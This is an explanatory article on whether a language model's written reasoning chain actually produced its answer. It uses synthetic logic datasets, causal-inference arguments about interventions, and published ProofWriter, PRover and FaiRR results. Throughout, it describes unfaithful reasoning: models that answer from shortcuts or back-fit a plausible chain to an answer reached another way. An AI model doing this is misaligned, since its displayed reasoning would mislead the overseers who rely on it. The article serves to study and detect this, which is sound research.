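# Why an answer that follows from its stated reasoning chain does not show that the model used the chain

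## Synthetic reasoning datasets and the meaning of faithful reasoning

Before answering a reasoning problem, a language model can write out intermediate steps, such as a proof, a list of relations, or a filled-in set of labels. These steps are the model's *chain*. A chain is *faithful* when the model actually used it to compute the answer. Showing that a chain is faithful requires evidence, though readers tend to assume it is because a person who shows their working has usually done that working.

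A reader needs a faithful chain to find out what the model relied on or to predict what it will do with the next question. A reader who only wants the right answer can just check the proof, because a valid proof supports its conclusion however the model reached it.

Much of the research on faithful reasoning uses synthetic datasets, whose problems a program generates from logical rules. In many of them, a fixed rule turns each chain into exactly one answer, so a computer can check over thousands of problems whether the chain is right and whether the answer follows from it. Some models pass nearly every time.

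### From question to chain to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. Gontier, Reddy and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Systematic Generalization in Neural Proof Generation with Transformers*, trained small models this way on puzzles about families. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind current language models.) Each training text held a story, a query, a proof and an answer, in that order, with a marker in front of each part. Training maximised

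L(θ) = Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁; θ),

where wᵢ is the i-th token and θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. At test time the researchers supplied the story and the query, and the model wrote the rest.

If q is the story and query together, c is the chain and a is the answer, the model samples its chain from P(c | q) and its answer from P(a | q, c). Because the answer is conditioned on q as well as c, the model could get it from the question without using the chain. The training objective rewards a high probability for the right answer token, regardless of which earlier tokens the model used to predict it.

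### Three families of datasets

Everyday questions are poorly suited to studying this, for two reasons given in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022). The model may have seen the facts in training and retrieve the answer instead of reasoning to it, and the questions may contain accidental patterns that give the answer away. A dataset built from explicit logic reduces the first problem and gives researchers some control over the second. It also lets them set the number of steps a problem needs and have a program check every step a model writes.

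*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of stories about family relations. A program draws a random family tree and adds every relation that follows from sixteen rules, such as the rule that a child of someone's child is that person's grandchild. It then picks one relation as the target and works backwards, at each step replacing a relation with two others that together imply it. The resulting facts prove the target, and the story states them but leaves the target out. To make the stories read naturally, crowd workers wrote 6,016 paraphrases of sets of one to three facts, which the program joins into longer stories.

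The task is to name the relation between two characters, choosing from a list that includes "son" and "niece". Sinha and colleagues chose the rules so that no combination of facts leads to more than one relation. They scored models only on the relation they named. Each example came with a proof, but none of their models used it. Gontier and colleagues trained their models to write out the proof. The benchmark was still in use in 2025, when *PBEBench* tested open-source models on it, including models built for long reasoning, without training them on the task.

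**RuleTaker** states its rules in the text, whereas CLUTRR requires a model to learn the rules of kinship from examples. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) generated small theories of 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules in templated English. One theory includes the fact that Bob is big and the rules that big people are rough and rough people are green. A program applies the rules until nothing new follows, recording the proofs. It then generates true-or-false questions at each depth of inference, which is the number of rule applications in the shortest proof. For example, "Bob is green" is true at depth 2. Any statement the theory does not prove counts as false, which logicians call the closed-world assumption.

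RuleTaker's models output a single true or false, with no reasoning chain. Clark and colleagues claimed only that a transformer can reproduce the input and output behaviour of a formal reasoner, and they left open whether it was "reasoning". *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) independently checked RuleTaker's underlying logic by comparing the semantics of one version with separate implementations built on solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical constraints has a solution.

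**ProofWriter** (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) adds reasoning chains to the RuleTaker theories by pairing each question with all of its possible proofs. A few questions have more than 3,000. Each proof is a graph that links facts to the rules they satisfy and rules to the conclusions they yield. A generated proof counts as correct only if it exactly matches one of the reference proofs. A second version of the data drops the closed-world assumption and allows the answer "unknown".

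One of the two ProofWriter models writes its answer before its proof, so the answer cannot depend on the proof text. The scoring still gives full marks when both are correct. Tafjord and colleagues say these proofs are post hoc and may not reflect steps the model would actually take. They contrast them with proofs from their other model, which derives one conclusion at a time and adds it to the text before deriving the next.

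PrOntoQA, Saparov and He's dataset, uses invented categories so that the model has no remembered facts about them to draw on. A program generates a small hierarchy of three to ten concepts with names like "wumpus", gives some of them properties, and picks a starting concept for a named individual. It builds the proof by walking up the hierarchy for a set number of steps, then translates everything into simple sentences. An example with real words would be that Fae is a cat and cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore, and no carnivore is herbivorous, so Fae is not herbivorous.

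Because the sentences come from a small grammar, a program can parse the model's chain back into logic. The program then grades each step on validity (whether it follows from earlier steps), atomicity (whether it applies exactly one rule) and utility (whether it stays on a path to the goal). A proof counts as correct if a path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, so a correct proof may contain a bad step outside that path. Saparov and He report four versions of proof accuracy. The strictest accepts only single steps of the kind found in the reference proof, and the others also allow skipped steps, an extra deduction rule, or both.

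Saparov and He also had to fix a flaw that let a model answer correctly without following the reasoning steps. In the first version of the data, a question such as whether Sally is a vertebrate came with exactly one sentence saying that some category is, or is not, a vertebrate. A model could find that sentence and check it for the word "not". InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, got almost every label right on this data. Saparov and He therefore added a distractor sentence that gives an unrelated category the opposite property. This removes the shortcut they found, but a model may still have others.

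### Florence and Betty

Gontier and colleagues give an example small enough to work through in full. The story has three facts:

- Natasha is Betty's granddaughter.
- Florence is Gregorio's sister.
- Gregorio is Natasha's brother.

The query is how Florence is related to Betty. The proof takes two steps. First, Gregorio is Betty's grandson because he is the brother of Natasha, Betty's granddaughter. Second, Florence is Betty's granddaughter because she is Gregorio's sister. Both steps use the rule that a sibling of someone's grandchild is also that person's grandchild, and the character's sex determines whether the word is "grandson" or "granddaughter".

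Without the names, the path from Florence to Betty is *sister, brother, granddaughter*. The rules reduce this list to a single relation. "Brother" followed by "granddaughter" gives "grandson", and "sister" followed by "grandson" gives "granddaughter". This fixed procedure, which takes a chain and returns exactly one answer, is the dataset's *deterministic map*, written f. Here, f(sister, brother, granddaughter) = granddaughter. If the chain is a written-out proof, f simply returns the relation that the proof establishes between the two people in the query. ProofWriter's map returns "true" for a proof of the statement and "false" for a proof of its negation. PrOntoQA's map compares the last sentence of the chain with the statement in the question.

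Suppose a model writes the chain ĉ and the answer â. *Agreement* means that the answer is the one the map gives for the model's own chain, â = f(ĉ). *Chain correctness* means that ĉ is valid for the problem under the dataset's rules or matches a reference chain. The outputs below are constructed to show how one can hold without the other.

| Chain the model writes | Answer it writes | Answer correct | Chain correct | Agreement |
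|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence is Gregorio's sister, Gregorio is Natasha's brother, Natasha is Betty's granddaughter | granddaughter | yes | yes | yes |
| The same chain | daughter | no | yes | no |
| As above, but Natasha is Betty's *daughter* | daughter | no | no | yes |
| As above, but Natasha is Betty's *daughter* | granddaughter | yes | no | no |
| Florence is Gregorio's daughter, Gregorio is Betty's son | granddaughter | yes | no | yes |

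In the last row, both facts contradict the story, yet the map turns them into the right answer. Scoring the chain against the story catches this error, which scoring only the answer and agreement would miss. Gontier and colleagues do this with a program that extracts the relations from each sentence of the proof, tests every step against the kinship rules, and confirms that each fact used either appears in the story or follows from an earlier step. They score the answer separately, against the true relation. When a model's proof and answer both get full marks, they must agree, because a valid proof of the queried relation can only lead to the true answer.

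The answer's position in the chain also varies. Gontier and colleagues trained models on four proof formats, two of which run backwards, starting with the step that concludes "Florence is the granddaughter of Betty". A model writing such a proof has to produce the answer in its first sentence, before writing the step that supports it.

### Correct, valid, convincing, faithful

The table has no column for faithfulness because faithfulness cannot be determined from the text of a chain and an answer. Discussions of model reasoning often confuse it with whether the answer is correct, whether the chain is valid, or whether the chain convinces a reader.

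Whether a chain is convincing, whether it is valid and whether it is faithful are mostly separate questions. The proofs that the ProofWriter model produces are strings of symbols and sentence labels, which can be valid but would convince hardly anyone at a glance. The chain that makes Florence a daughter of Gregorio reads well but is false. A chain can also be faithful and wrong. Suppose a model misreads the story, takes Natasha for Betty's daughter, works through the steps from there and answers "daughter". Its chain then accurately describes how it went wrong, which is what someone looking for the error would want.

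Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible from faithful explanations for language software in general. An explanation is *plausible* to the degree that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the degree that it reflects the model's reasoning process. Their example of plausible but unfaithful explanations is the output of an added component that learns from human-written explanations to generate similar ones. These explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg consider confusing the two dangerous. A judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than a judge with no explanation.

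Two of their guidelines apply directly to scores on synthetic datasets. The first is that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because people who cannot see how the model works can only report whether an explanation sounds right. The second is that such tests should not rely on reference answers supplied by humans, because those answers encode what the model *should* do. Chain correctness is also a comparison with what the model should do. Using a program to make the comparison avoids errors caused by fatigue or fluent prose, but the program still applies the dataset designer's idea of good reasoning.

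Agreement is a more promising candidate because it needs no reference answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar measure for explanations that are themselves small decision procedures, such as decision trees. Researchers measure the *fidelity* of such an explanation, meaning how often it gives the same output as the model it explains. A chain together with the deterministic map works much like such a procedure, and agreement is its fidelity. Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires what Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. One direction of this assumption is fairly safe. If the map and the model give different answers, the model either was not applying the map to its chain or made a mistake while doing so. But a perfect agreement score would show faithfulness only if the other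 direction also held, so that matching answers implied a matching process.

Jacovi and Goldberg were writing mainly about heat maps over input words and explanations produced after the fact. A chain that comes before the answer has a better claim to faithfulness than those, because the model at least has it as input when producing the answer. They would still ask for evidence, because in their view even a system designed to be interpretable has to be tested before that interpretability is more than a claim. They also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, which suits chains because a model might use its chain on long problems and ignore it on short ones.

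Gontier and colleagues wondered whether their proof-writing models produced proofs "in a decoupled way from the computations yielding the final answer", because models that answered without any proof did so well. Even if a model wrote a correct chain and a correct answer for every problem in the test set, its perfect score would not show that it used the chains to compute its answers.

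## Why perfect agreement fits several different computations

A model can get every chain and every answer right using several different computations, and the text it writes is the same in each case. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) train small transformers on arithmetic of the form a × b − c or a × b + c, a task small enough for a reader to count every possible chain. The model reads a question such as 2 × 9 − 19, writes one intermediate step, 18 − 19, and then the answer. The arithmetic is modulo 97, so the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again at 0. Since 18 − 19 is one below zero, the answer is 96.

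Let X be the question, M the chain and Y the answer. Two fixed rules produce every clean example:

M = f₁(X), Y = f₂(M).

Here f₁ does the multiplication and copies the rest, and f₂, the dataset's deterministic map, does the remaining addition or subtraction. Applying f₁ and then f₂ gives f₂(f₁(X)), which maps the question directly to the answer. A network that has learned this combined rule can answer without the chain.

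### Three models that write the same text

Model A computes M from X and then Y from M. Once it has written 18 − 19, it does the subtraction and gets 96 without using the question again.

Model B computes M from X and, separately, Y from X. It writes 18 − 19 because training rewarded that text in that place, and it gets 96 from 2 × 9 − 19. It may well multiply 2 by 9 to do this, which would produce an 18 somewhere in its activations (the numbers that a network computes internally at each token), but it doesn't use the 18 in the written chain to compute the answer.

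Model C computes Y first and then writes an M that leads to it. It can do this because a transformer predicting one token can draw on activations from earlier tokens, so an answer it computed while reading the question is still available while it writes the chain. Model C computes 96 while reading the question, writes a step that comes to 96, and then outputs the 96 it already had.

Training cannot tell these models apart if the data are free of errors. The numbers in the question are random, so no model can predict them. What a model can reduce is its loss on the rest of the text:

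loss = −log P(M | X) − log P(Y | X, M).

On the example above, all three models give probability 1 to the step 18 − 19 and then probability 1 to the answer 96. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so each model has zero loss, and training does not favor one over another. At test time, all three write correct chains, correct answers and answers that follow from the chains. A larger test set would not distinguish them, because new questions follow the same two rules.

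Models A and B differ in how they respond to a chain that does not belong to the question. Suppose someone replaces 18 with 50 in the chain but not in the question. Model A subtracts 19 from 50 and answers 31, while Model B answers 96 because it works from the question.

The middle number could take any of 97 values, but for this question only 18 ever occurs in clean data, so the model's response to the other 96 is untested. A model could give any of 97 answers for each of those values, which makes 97⁹⁶ possible behaviours, a number with 191 digits, all of which get a perfect score. Clean examples also can't show whether model A takes the 19 from the chain or from the question, where it also appears.

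Models B and C are harder to distinguish. Both give 96 whatever chain they are given, so changing the chain cannot separate them. They differ only in how the network produces the chain.

Mistakes would help a little to distinguish these computations. Suppose a model multiplies badly and writes 17 − 19. Model A then answers 95. Model B answers 96, which doesn't match the chain, if its separate calculation is correct. Model C would also write 17 − 19 if it had already reached the wrong answer, 95. So if a model's answers always match its chains, even when the chains are wrong, it is probably not running two unrelated calculations. It could still be model C, or a version of model B in which one faulty multiplication feeds both the chain and the answer. When a model makes no mistakes, researchers don't have this evidence.

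### Consistency and intervention

Wang and colleagues distinguish two definitions of faithful reasoning. Under the *consistency-based* definition, a model reasons faithfully if it writes both the correct step and the correct answer for every question. The chain must therefore be correct as well as agree with the answer. Models A, B and C all satisfy this definition.

Wang and colleagues see two drawbacks in this definition. First, it covers few combinations of question, step and answer. Their task has 2 × 97³ = 1,825,346 possible questions, each with one consistent chain. If any question could precede any step and any answer, only one combination in 1,825,346 would be consistent, and the definition places no requirement on the rest. Second, a model may have written a consistent chain as an explanation after the fact.

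Their *intervention-based* definition concerns what the model does with any question and any step, including pairs that do not match. Let e₁ be the question, e₂ the step, and f̂₂(e₁, e₂) the answer that the model gives when it has both in front of it. Wang and colleagues define two extremes:

- **Stepwise reasoning:** f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f₂(e₂) for all e₁ and e₂, with probability 1.
- **Skip-step reasoning:** f̂₂(e₁, e₂) = f₂(f₁(e₁)) for all e₁ and e₂, with probability 1.

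Model A does stepwise reasoning, while models B and C do skip-step reasoning. Wang and colleagues call a model perfectly faithful if it reasons stepwise and always writes the correct first step. Every perfectly faithful model passes the consistency-based test, but model B also passes it and is not perfectly faithful, because it does skip-step reasoning.

Perfect faithfulness is a stricter standard than using the chain. A model that reasons step by step but writes 17 − 19 and answers 95 is not perfectly faithful, even if it used its chain.

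Wang and colleagues note that a model trained on clean data could learn to answer from the question, from the step, or from a mixture of the two, and reach zero loss and perfect consistency in each case. (Their paper prints the question route as f₁(e₁), but that is a step, so they seem to mean f₂(f₁(e₁)).) The networks they trained on clean data did learn to follow the chain, but establishing this required altered chains.

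### Working back from the answer

Model C starts from the answer and works backwards. In this task, the answer and the last operation are enough to determine the middle number. If the answer is 96 and the last operation was to subtract 19, the middle number must be 96 + 19 = 115, which is 18 modulo 97. No other number works, because subtracting 19 from two different numbers never gives the same result. A model that settles on the right answer and copies "− 19" from the question will therefore reconstruct the reference chain every time, so checking its chains against the reference chains gives no evidence against back-fitting.

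Other deterministic maps lose information, and for these the check provides some evidence. Suppose an invented rubric for marking a student's work has eight true-or-false items worth one point each. The chain is the completed rubric and the answer is the total score. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to complete the rubric, and 70 of them give a score of 4. A model that picked a rubric to fit a score of 4, using only that score, would match the reference rubric one time in 70. If all 256 rubrics were equally common, fitting rubrics to scores in this way would match the reference in 9 cases out of 256, or about 3.5%. Matches for scores of 0 and 8 would provide no evidence, because only one rubric fits each score.

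A model that matches the reference rubric on hundreds of student answers must therefore be using the student's work to mark the individual items, not just choosing items that fit the score. But model B also marks the eight items from the student's work, and it separately forms an overall score from the same work. If it does both well, its rubrics match the reference and its scores equal the rubric totals, even though it never adds up the items. The same results also fit a more careful version of model C, which settles on a score and then uses the student's work to decide which items to mark true.

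In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) study real tasks of this kind, including grading chemistry answers with rubrics of six to eight weighted items. They deliberately chose tasks with a deterministic map, and agreement is one of their measures. They say high agreement does not establish that the model relied on the rubric, because a shortcut from the input could lead to the same decision.

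Some edits to a chain cannot distinguish model A from model B. In the rubric, changing one true item to false and one false item to true leaves the score at 4, so both models would answer 4, but for different reasons. For a rubric that scores 4, 69 alternative rubrics also score 4 and the other 186 imply a different score. In the arithmetic task, each of the 96 alternative middle numbers implies a different answer, so A and B would give different answers for all of them.

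### When the chain never varies on its own

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when two treatments always come together. *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery* (Pitts, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examines whether anaesthetic drugs given during pregnancy harm the child. Earlier research found a 31% higher risk of certain behavioural disorders in children whose mothers had an appendix or gallbladder removed while pregnant. But every mother who had the surgery also had anaesthesia, and no mother had anaesthesia without surgery, so either could be responsible. The records cover nearly 16.8 million births, but more records of the same kind would not help, because none would show the effect of anaesthesia alone.

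Comparing the effects of different combinations of causes requires data in which each combination has a non-zero probability. Clean reasoning data doesn't meet this condition, called *positivity*. For example, the question 2 × 9 − 19 has zero probability of appearing with the step 50 − 19.

In causal inference, a quantity is *identifiable* within a class of models if any two models in the class that produce the same distribution of observed data also give the same value for that quantity. This is Judea Pearl's standard definition, which Chen and Darwiche (2024) use in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*. Models A and B produce the same distribution of questions, chains and answers. But if an experimenter sets the chain for 2 × 9 − 19 to 50 − 19, the probability of the answer 31 is 1 under model A and 0 under model B. The effect of the chain on the answer is therefore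 not identifiable from clean data.

Chen and Darwiche discuss a three-variable case with the same structure, in which one variable influences both a cause and its outcome. In the present setting the question influences both the chain and the answer. Writing do(m) for an experimenter's act of setting the chain to m, the usual formula is

P(y | do(m)) = Σₓ P(y | x, m) P(x).

This formula works if P(m | x) is above zero for every chain and every question. In clean data, P(m | x) is 1 for one chain and 0 for all the others for each question, so most of the terms P(y | x, m) are zero divided by zero.

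Chen and Darwiche's main results show that knowing that some variables are deterministic can make an unidentifiable effect identifiable. That knowledge does not help here, because models A and B are both fully deterministic and still give different answers when the chain is edited.

#### Direct and indirect effects

Whether the model bypasses its chain is a question about direct effects. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper that first appeared in 2001, defines two kinds. The *controlled direct effect* is the change in the answer when the question changes and the experimenter holds the chain at a chosen value. For the *natural direct effect*, the chain stays as it would have been under the old question. With no hidden common causes, the natural direct effect of moving from an old question x* to a new question x is

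NDE = Σₘ [E(Y | x, m) − E(Y | x*, m)] P(m | x*),

where E stands for an average.

For example, the old question might be 3 × 9 − 19, with the chain 27 − 19 and the answer 8, and the new question might be 2 × 9 − 19. The formula requires the average answer to the new question among examples with the old chain, but clean data contain no such examples. Model A would still answer 8, so the question would have no direct effect on its answer, whereas Model B would answer 96.

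Proofs that direct and indirect effects can be estimated include the missing condition as an assumption. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, assume that every value of the intermediate variable has a non-zero probability under each treatment. For some effects, *Clarifying causal mediation analysis* (2020) requires only that the values that occur under one condition include all those that occur under the other. Two questions with different chains don't meet even this weaker requirement, because each question has only one chain. Questions that share a chain do meet it, such as 2 × 9 − 19 and 3 × 6 − 19, which both lead to 18 − 19. But these questions also share the answer 96, so models A, B and C all respond to them in the same way.

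#### What statistical tests would find

An analyst of clean data could therefore reach either conclusion. Among examples with the same chain, knowing the question does not improve a prediction of the answer, which looks like evidence for model A. Among examples with the same question, the chain is always the same, so knowing it does not improve the prediction either. That looks like evidence for model B.

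If every combination of question, chain and answer occurred in the data, these two findings could both hold only if the answer were unrelated to both the question and the chain. *Causal Networks* (Verma and Pearl, 2013, originally from 1988) calls this rule the *intersection* property and restricts it to strictly positive probabilities. In deterministic data, some combinations never occur, so the rule doesn't apply and both findings hold even though the answer depends entirely on the question.

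The same thing happens when researchers draw the possible causes as a graph. Model A's graph has arrows from question to chain and from chain to answer. *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) describes an operation that applies when a variable's causes fully determine it. The operation replaces each arrow leaving that variable with arrows from its causes. Applying it to the chain in model A's graph replaces the arrow from chain to answer with one from question to answer, which gives model B's graph.

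*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives a three-variable example of this kind, in which the first variable determines the second and the second influences the third. The data contain an independence that the true graph does not imply, so the PC algorithm, a standard method that infers causal graphs from independences, is no longer reliable.

An intervention removes the ambiguity. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) describes a case close to model B, with three yes-or-no variables. The second is almost a copy of the first, and the third depends far more on the first than on the second. Without intervention, the second variable predicts the third well. Once an experimenter sets the second variable, it no longer depends on the first, and using it to predict the third can give worse results than ignoring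 it.

#### Assumptions that can fill the gap

Researchers can sometimes make up for missing combinations with outside knowledge. In *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) consider how many heart attacks would occur if smokers switched to nicotine-free cigarettes. Their data come from a time when no such cigarettes existed, so people took in nicotine and the other contents of cigarettes together or not at all. The effect is still identifiable if nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, the other contents do not affect blood pressure, and nothing unmeasured influences both blood pressure and heart attacks. Pitts and colleagues take a similar approach to surgery and anaesthesia but do not claim to have fully overcome the problem.

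For a language model, the corresponding assumption would be that the question affects the answer only through the chain, which is what is in dispute. Somov and colleagues face this problem when they call their setting a "front-door" structure. Pearl's front-door criterion requires the intermediate variable to carry the whole effect of the input, but in their account the model predicts its decision from both the input and the rubric. Their tests do not depend on the "front-door" label, because they edit the rubric and observe the result.

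Robins and colleagues also warn against treating independences that follow from determinism as evidence for a causal claim. In their example, the claim can be tested once nicotine-free cigarettes go on sale and researchers can assign people to smoke them. Researchers who study language models can already run such a test by changing the 18 in the model's reasoning chain to 50 and running the model again.

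### Is the simplest explanation that the model used its chain?

Someone might accept all this and still think model A is the most likely, because the model wrote a step and then the answer that follows from it. Supposing that it ignored the step and reached the same answer another way seems needlessly complicated.

This may be a good reason to favour model A at the outset, but a perfect score does not strengthen it. By Bayes' rule,

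P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)].

Both models give the clean outputs a probability of 1, so the last factor is 1 and the odds do not change. Someone who thought model A three times as likely as model B before seeing the test results should still think so after a million perfect answers.

Whether model A is simpler depends on the task. Wang and colleagues suggest that training favours the simpler of two rules when both are about equally accurate. In their task, getting the answer from the chain's 18 − 19 takes one operation and getting it from the question's 2 × 9 − 19 takes two, which favours the chain. When they lengthened the questions to (a + b) × c − d without changing the final step, their models kept following the chain at higher levels of error in the training chains. This supports the objection for tasks in which most of the operations are done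 in the chain.

The same preference for simple rules can favour model B. In the first version of PrOntoQA, checking one sentence for the word "not" was much easier than following a proof of several steps. Multiplication offers similar shortcuts, since anything times zero is zero. A model that could answer the questions before it was trained to write chains already has a way to answer without them, so it would have to learn an extra rule to use the chain.

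The objection is much stronger when a problem needs so many operations that the network cannot complete them without writing anything down. Model B would then get answers wrong, so the last factor in the formula would no longer be 1, and a long run of correct answers would be evidence against model B. But someone has to measure how well the particular model does without a chain. RuleTaker's models, for instance, answered questions that took several steps of inference without writing any of the steps down.

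### What each model would do under a test

An experimenter can produce the combinations missing from clean data by editing the chain, removing it, or changing an answer that the model holds internally before it begins to write. The table shows what each model would do with the question 2 × 9 − 19.

| Intervention | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Writes 18 − 19, answers 96 | Writes 18 − 19, answers 96 | Writes 18 − 19, answers 96 |
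| Edit the chain to 50 − 19 | Answers 31 | Answers 96 | Answers 96 |
| Remove the chain or replace it with irrelevant text | Can only guess, with a 1 in 97 chance of being right | Answers 96 | Answers 96 |
| Change the internally held answer from 96 to 31 before the chain begins | Holds no answer yet, so writes 18 − 19 and answers 96 | Writes 18 − 19, answers 31 if it had already computed its answer | Writes 50 − 19, answers 31 |

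The first two interventions distinguish model A from the others, but only changing the held answer distinguishes B from C. After that change, model C writes a chain and an answer that agree perfectly with each other but are both wrong for the question.

A real model may combine these types. For example, it might choose an answer, write a chain to fit it, and then compute its final answer from that chain. If the chain were edited to 50 − 19, the model would answer 31, as model A would. But changing the answer it first chose would change the chain it wrote. An edit test alone shows what the model does with a chain once it is written, not how the model came to write it.

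Wang and colleagues describe another mixture. When the question and the chain lead to the same answer, the model gives that answer. When they conflict, it spreads its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers. It too would get a perfect score on clean data. After the edit to 50 − 19, it would favour neither 31 nor 96, so an experimenter who recorded only whether the answer had changed could easily mistake it for model A.

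## What published proof scores show

Researchers mostly tested the first proof-writing models on unaltered problems and reported the percentages of correct answers and correct proofs. The results in this section date from 2020 to 2022 and come from models much weaker than current ones. They are still useful because some of these systems scored about as well as the rest even though their proofs cannot have produced their answers.

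### PRover: separate modules for answer and proof

*PRover* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first system to produce proofs for RuleTaker's questions. The system adds three small classifiers to RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer that turns each token of a text into a vector. The first classifier takes a vector that summarises the whole text and outputs true or false. The second predicts whether each fact or rule belongs in the proof. The third gives a probability to every possible arrow between these facts and rules. Training minimises the sum of the three classifiers' errors.

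A conventional optimisation program then assembles the proof by choosing the arrows that maximise

Σ [φe + (1 − φ)(1 − e)],

where φ is the predicted probability of an arrow, and e is 1 if the arrow goes into the proof and 0 if it stays out. The program may connect only the facts and rules already selected, may not draw an arrow into a fact, and must leave the proof in one connected piece. The answer classifier never receives the result.

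On 20,192 test questions, PRover got 99.3% of answers right and 87.1% of proofs exactly right. At depth 5, the deepest questions, it still got 99.3% of answers right but only 65.1% of proofs. RuleTaker's model, which has the same answer classifier but no proof modules, got 99.2% of answers right overall.

Saha and colleagues also counted the questions on which PRover got both the answer and the proof right. This figure was again 87.1%, and they took its match with proof accuracy as confirmation that answers and proofs were consistent. But with answers at 99.3% and proofs at 87.1%, the joint figure had to fall between 86.4% and 87.1%, however the two were related. Because it came out at the top of this range, PRover's few wrong answers must have fallen almost entirely on questions where its proof was also wrong. Two classifiers that share an encoder would show that pattern if the same questions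 were hard for both, even though neither sees the other's output.

When Saha and colleagues trained PRover and RuleTaker only on questions that need no inference, PRover scored about 15 percentage points higher on a test that included deeper questions. They credit PRover's extra supervision from proofs. So learning to predict proofs can change how a model answers, even when its answer classifier never receives a proof.

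### ProofWriter: whole proofs and single steps

Tafjord and colleagues compared two ways of generating a proof with T5, a pretrained transformer that maps one text to another. The *all-at-once* model writes its answer before its proof. The *iterative* model receives only the theory and a request for a single-step inference. A program adds each new conclusion to the input and repeats the request until the model outputs "None". The program then searches the accumulated conclusions for the statement in the question or its negation, and uses a default answer if it finds neither.

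The table gives percentages for the 11-billion-parameter versions under the closed-world assumption. Both were trained on theories with questions up to depth 3, so their training included no questions at depths 4 or 5.

| Proof depth | All-at-once: answers | All-at-once: proofs | Iterative: answers | Iterative: proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proof exists | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
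| 1 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.4 |
| 2 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 99.2 | 93.4 | 99.7 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 95.4 | 69.9 | 99.7 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 72.9 | 27.4 | 98.9 | 87.8 |
| All | 96.6 | 88.9 | 99.7 | 95.4 |

Tafjord and colleagues took this as evidence that the iterative method generalises better to long proofs. It does, but this is poor evidence about faithfulness. When they trained the all-at-once model on questions up to depth 5, it scored 99.6% on answers and 97.2% on proofs, against 99.7% and 95.4% for the iterative model, and its proofs were more accurate at every depth from 1 to 5. Yet the all-at-once model's proofs come too late to contribute to its answers, so ranking the two models by proof accuracy would put the wrong one ahead on faithfulness.

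The gap between answer and proof scores also differed by model size. A smaller all-at-once model, with 770 million parameters and training up to depth 3, got 92.3% of depth-5 answers right but only 12.4% of the proofs. The larger model got fewer answers right (72.9%) but more proofs (27.4%).

Tafjord and colleagues also tried to verify the all-at-once proofs. For each step of a proof, they gave the model only the facts and rule it had cited and asked whether the conclusion followed. At the depths covered in training, nearly all the correct proofs passed. At depth 5, the model trained to depth 3 gave correct proofs for 27.4% of questions, and about half of those proofs passed (13.8% of questions). Passing shows that the model accepts a step when asked about it, but a model can accept a step that it never used.

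### FaiRR's objection to the iterative model

Tafjord and colleagues call the iterative proofs faithful "by definition" because the model produced each inference in them. They have a good case for the proof as a whole. The iterative model never sees the question, so it cannot choose an answer and then fit a proof to it, and the program gets the answer by searching the model's conclusions.

Sanyal, Singh and Ren (2022), in *FaiRR*, object to how the model carries out each step. In one of Tafjord and colleagues' examples, the model reads a theory of 27 sentences, writes "The cow is rough", and then cites the two sentences saying that the cow likes the bald eagle and that anything that likes the bald eagle is rough. The model has all 27 sentences in view when it writes the conclusion, so it could have used sentences other than the two it cites. Sanyal and colleagues think a faithful reasoner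 would first select its rule and facts and then infer from those alone, and they built their own system that way.

The order of the text only makes this possible, so Sanyal and colleagues looked for cases where it happened. They took theories on which the iterative model had made mistakes, deleted everything irrelevant to an inference, and then put sentences back. Given "If someone is blue then they are quiet" and "Chris is blue", the model correctly concluded that Chris is quiet. When "Steve is blue" was added, it concluded that Dave is quiet and cited the rule and the sentence about Chris. Dave appears nowhere in the input, so the conclusion cannot have followed from the cited sentences. Sanyal and colleagues picked these cases by hand from the model's errors, so the cases show that such steps occur but not how often.

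The theories in that test used names that were not in the model's training data. Changing the names alone cut the iterative model's accuracy at depth 3 from 99.7% to 72.7% for answers and from 99.1% to 67.8% for proofs. Substituting unfamiliar adjectives lowered accuracy much less. The names make no logical difference to any of these proofs, so part of the near-perfect original score depended on something other than the logic. Answer and proof accuracy fell together, though, so checking only how well answers matched proofs would have shown little change.

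### NLProofS: one proof for each side

Withholding the question keeps a model from aiming its proof at an answer, but it also leads the model to derive many irrelevant conclusions. In *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) let their system, NLProofS, see the statement it is trying to prove, though they knew this risked proofs aimed at that statement. An earlier system, EntailmentWriter, had to prove that the next new moon will occur on June 30, from the premises that a new moon is a phase of the moon and that a phase recurs after 28 days. It wrote the intermediate conclusion that the next new moon will occur 28 days after June 2. No premise mentions June, but June 2 is 28 days before the date in the statement to be proved, so the system seems to have back-fitted this step.

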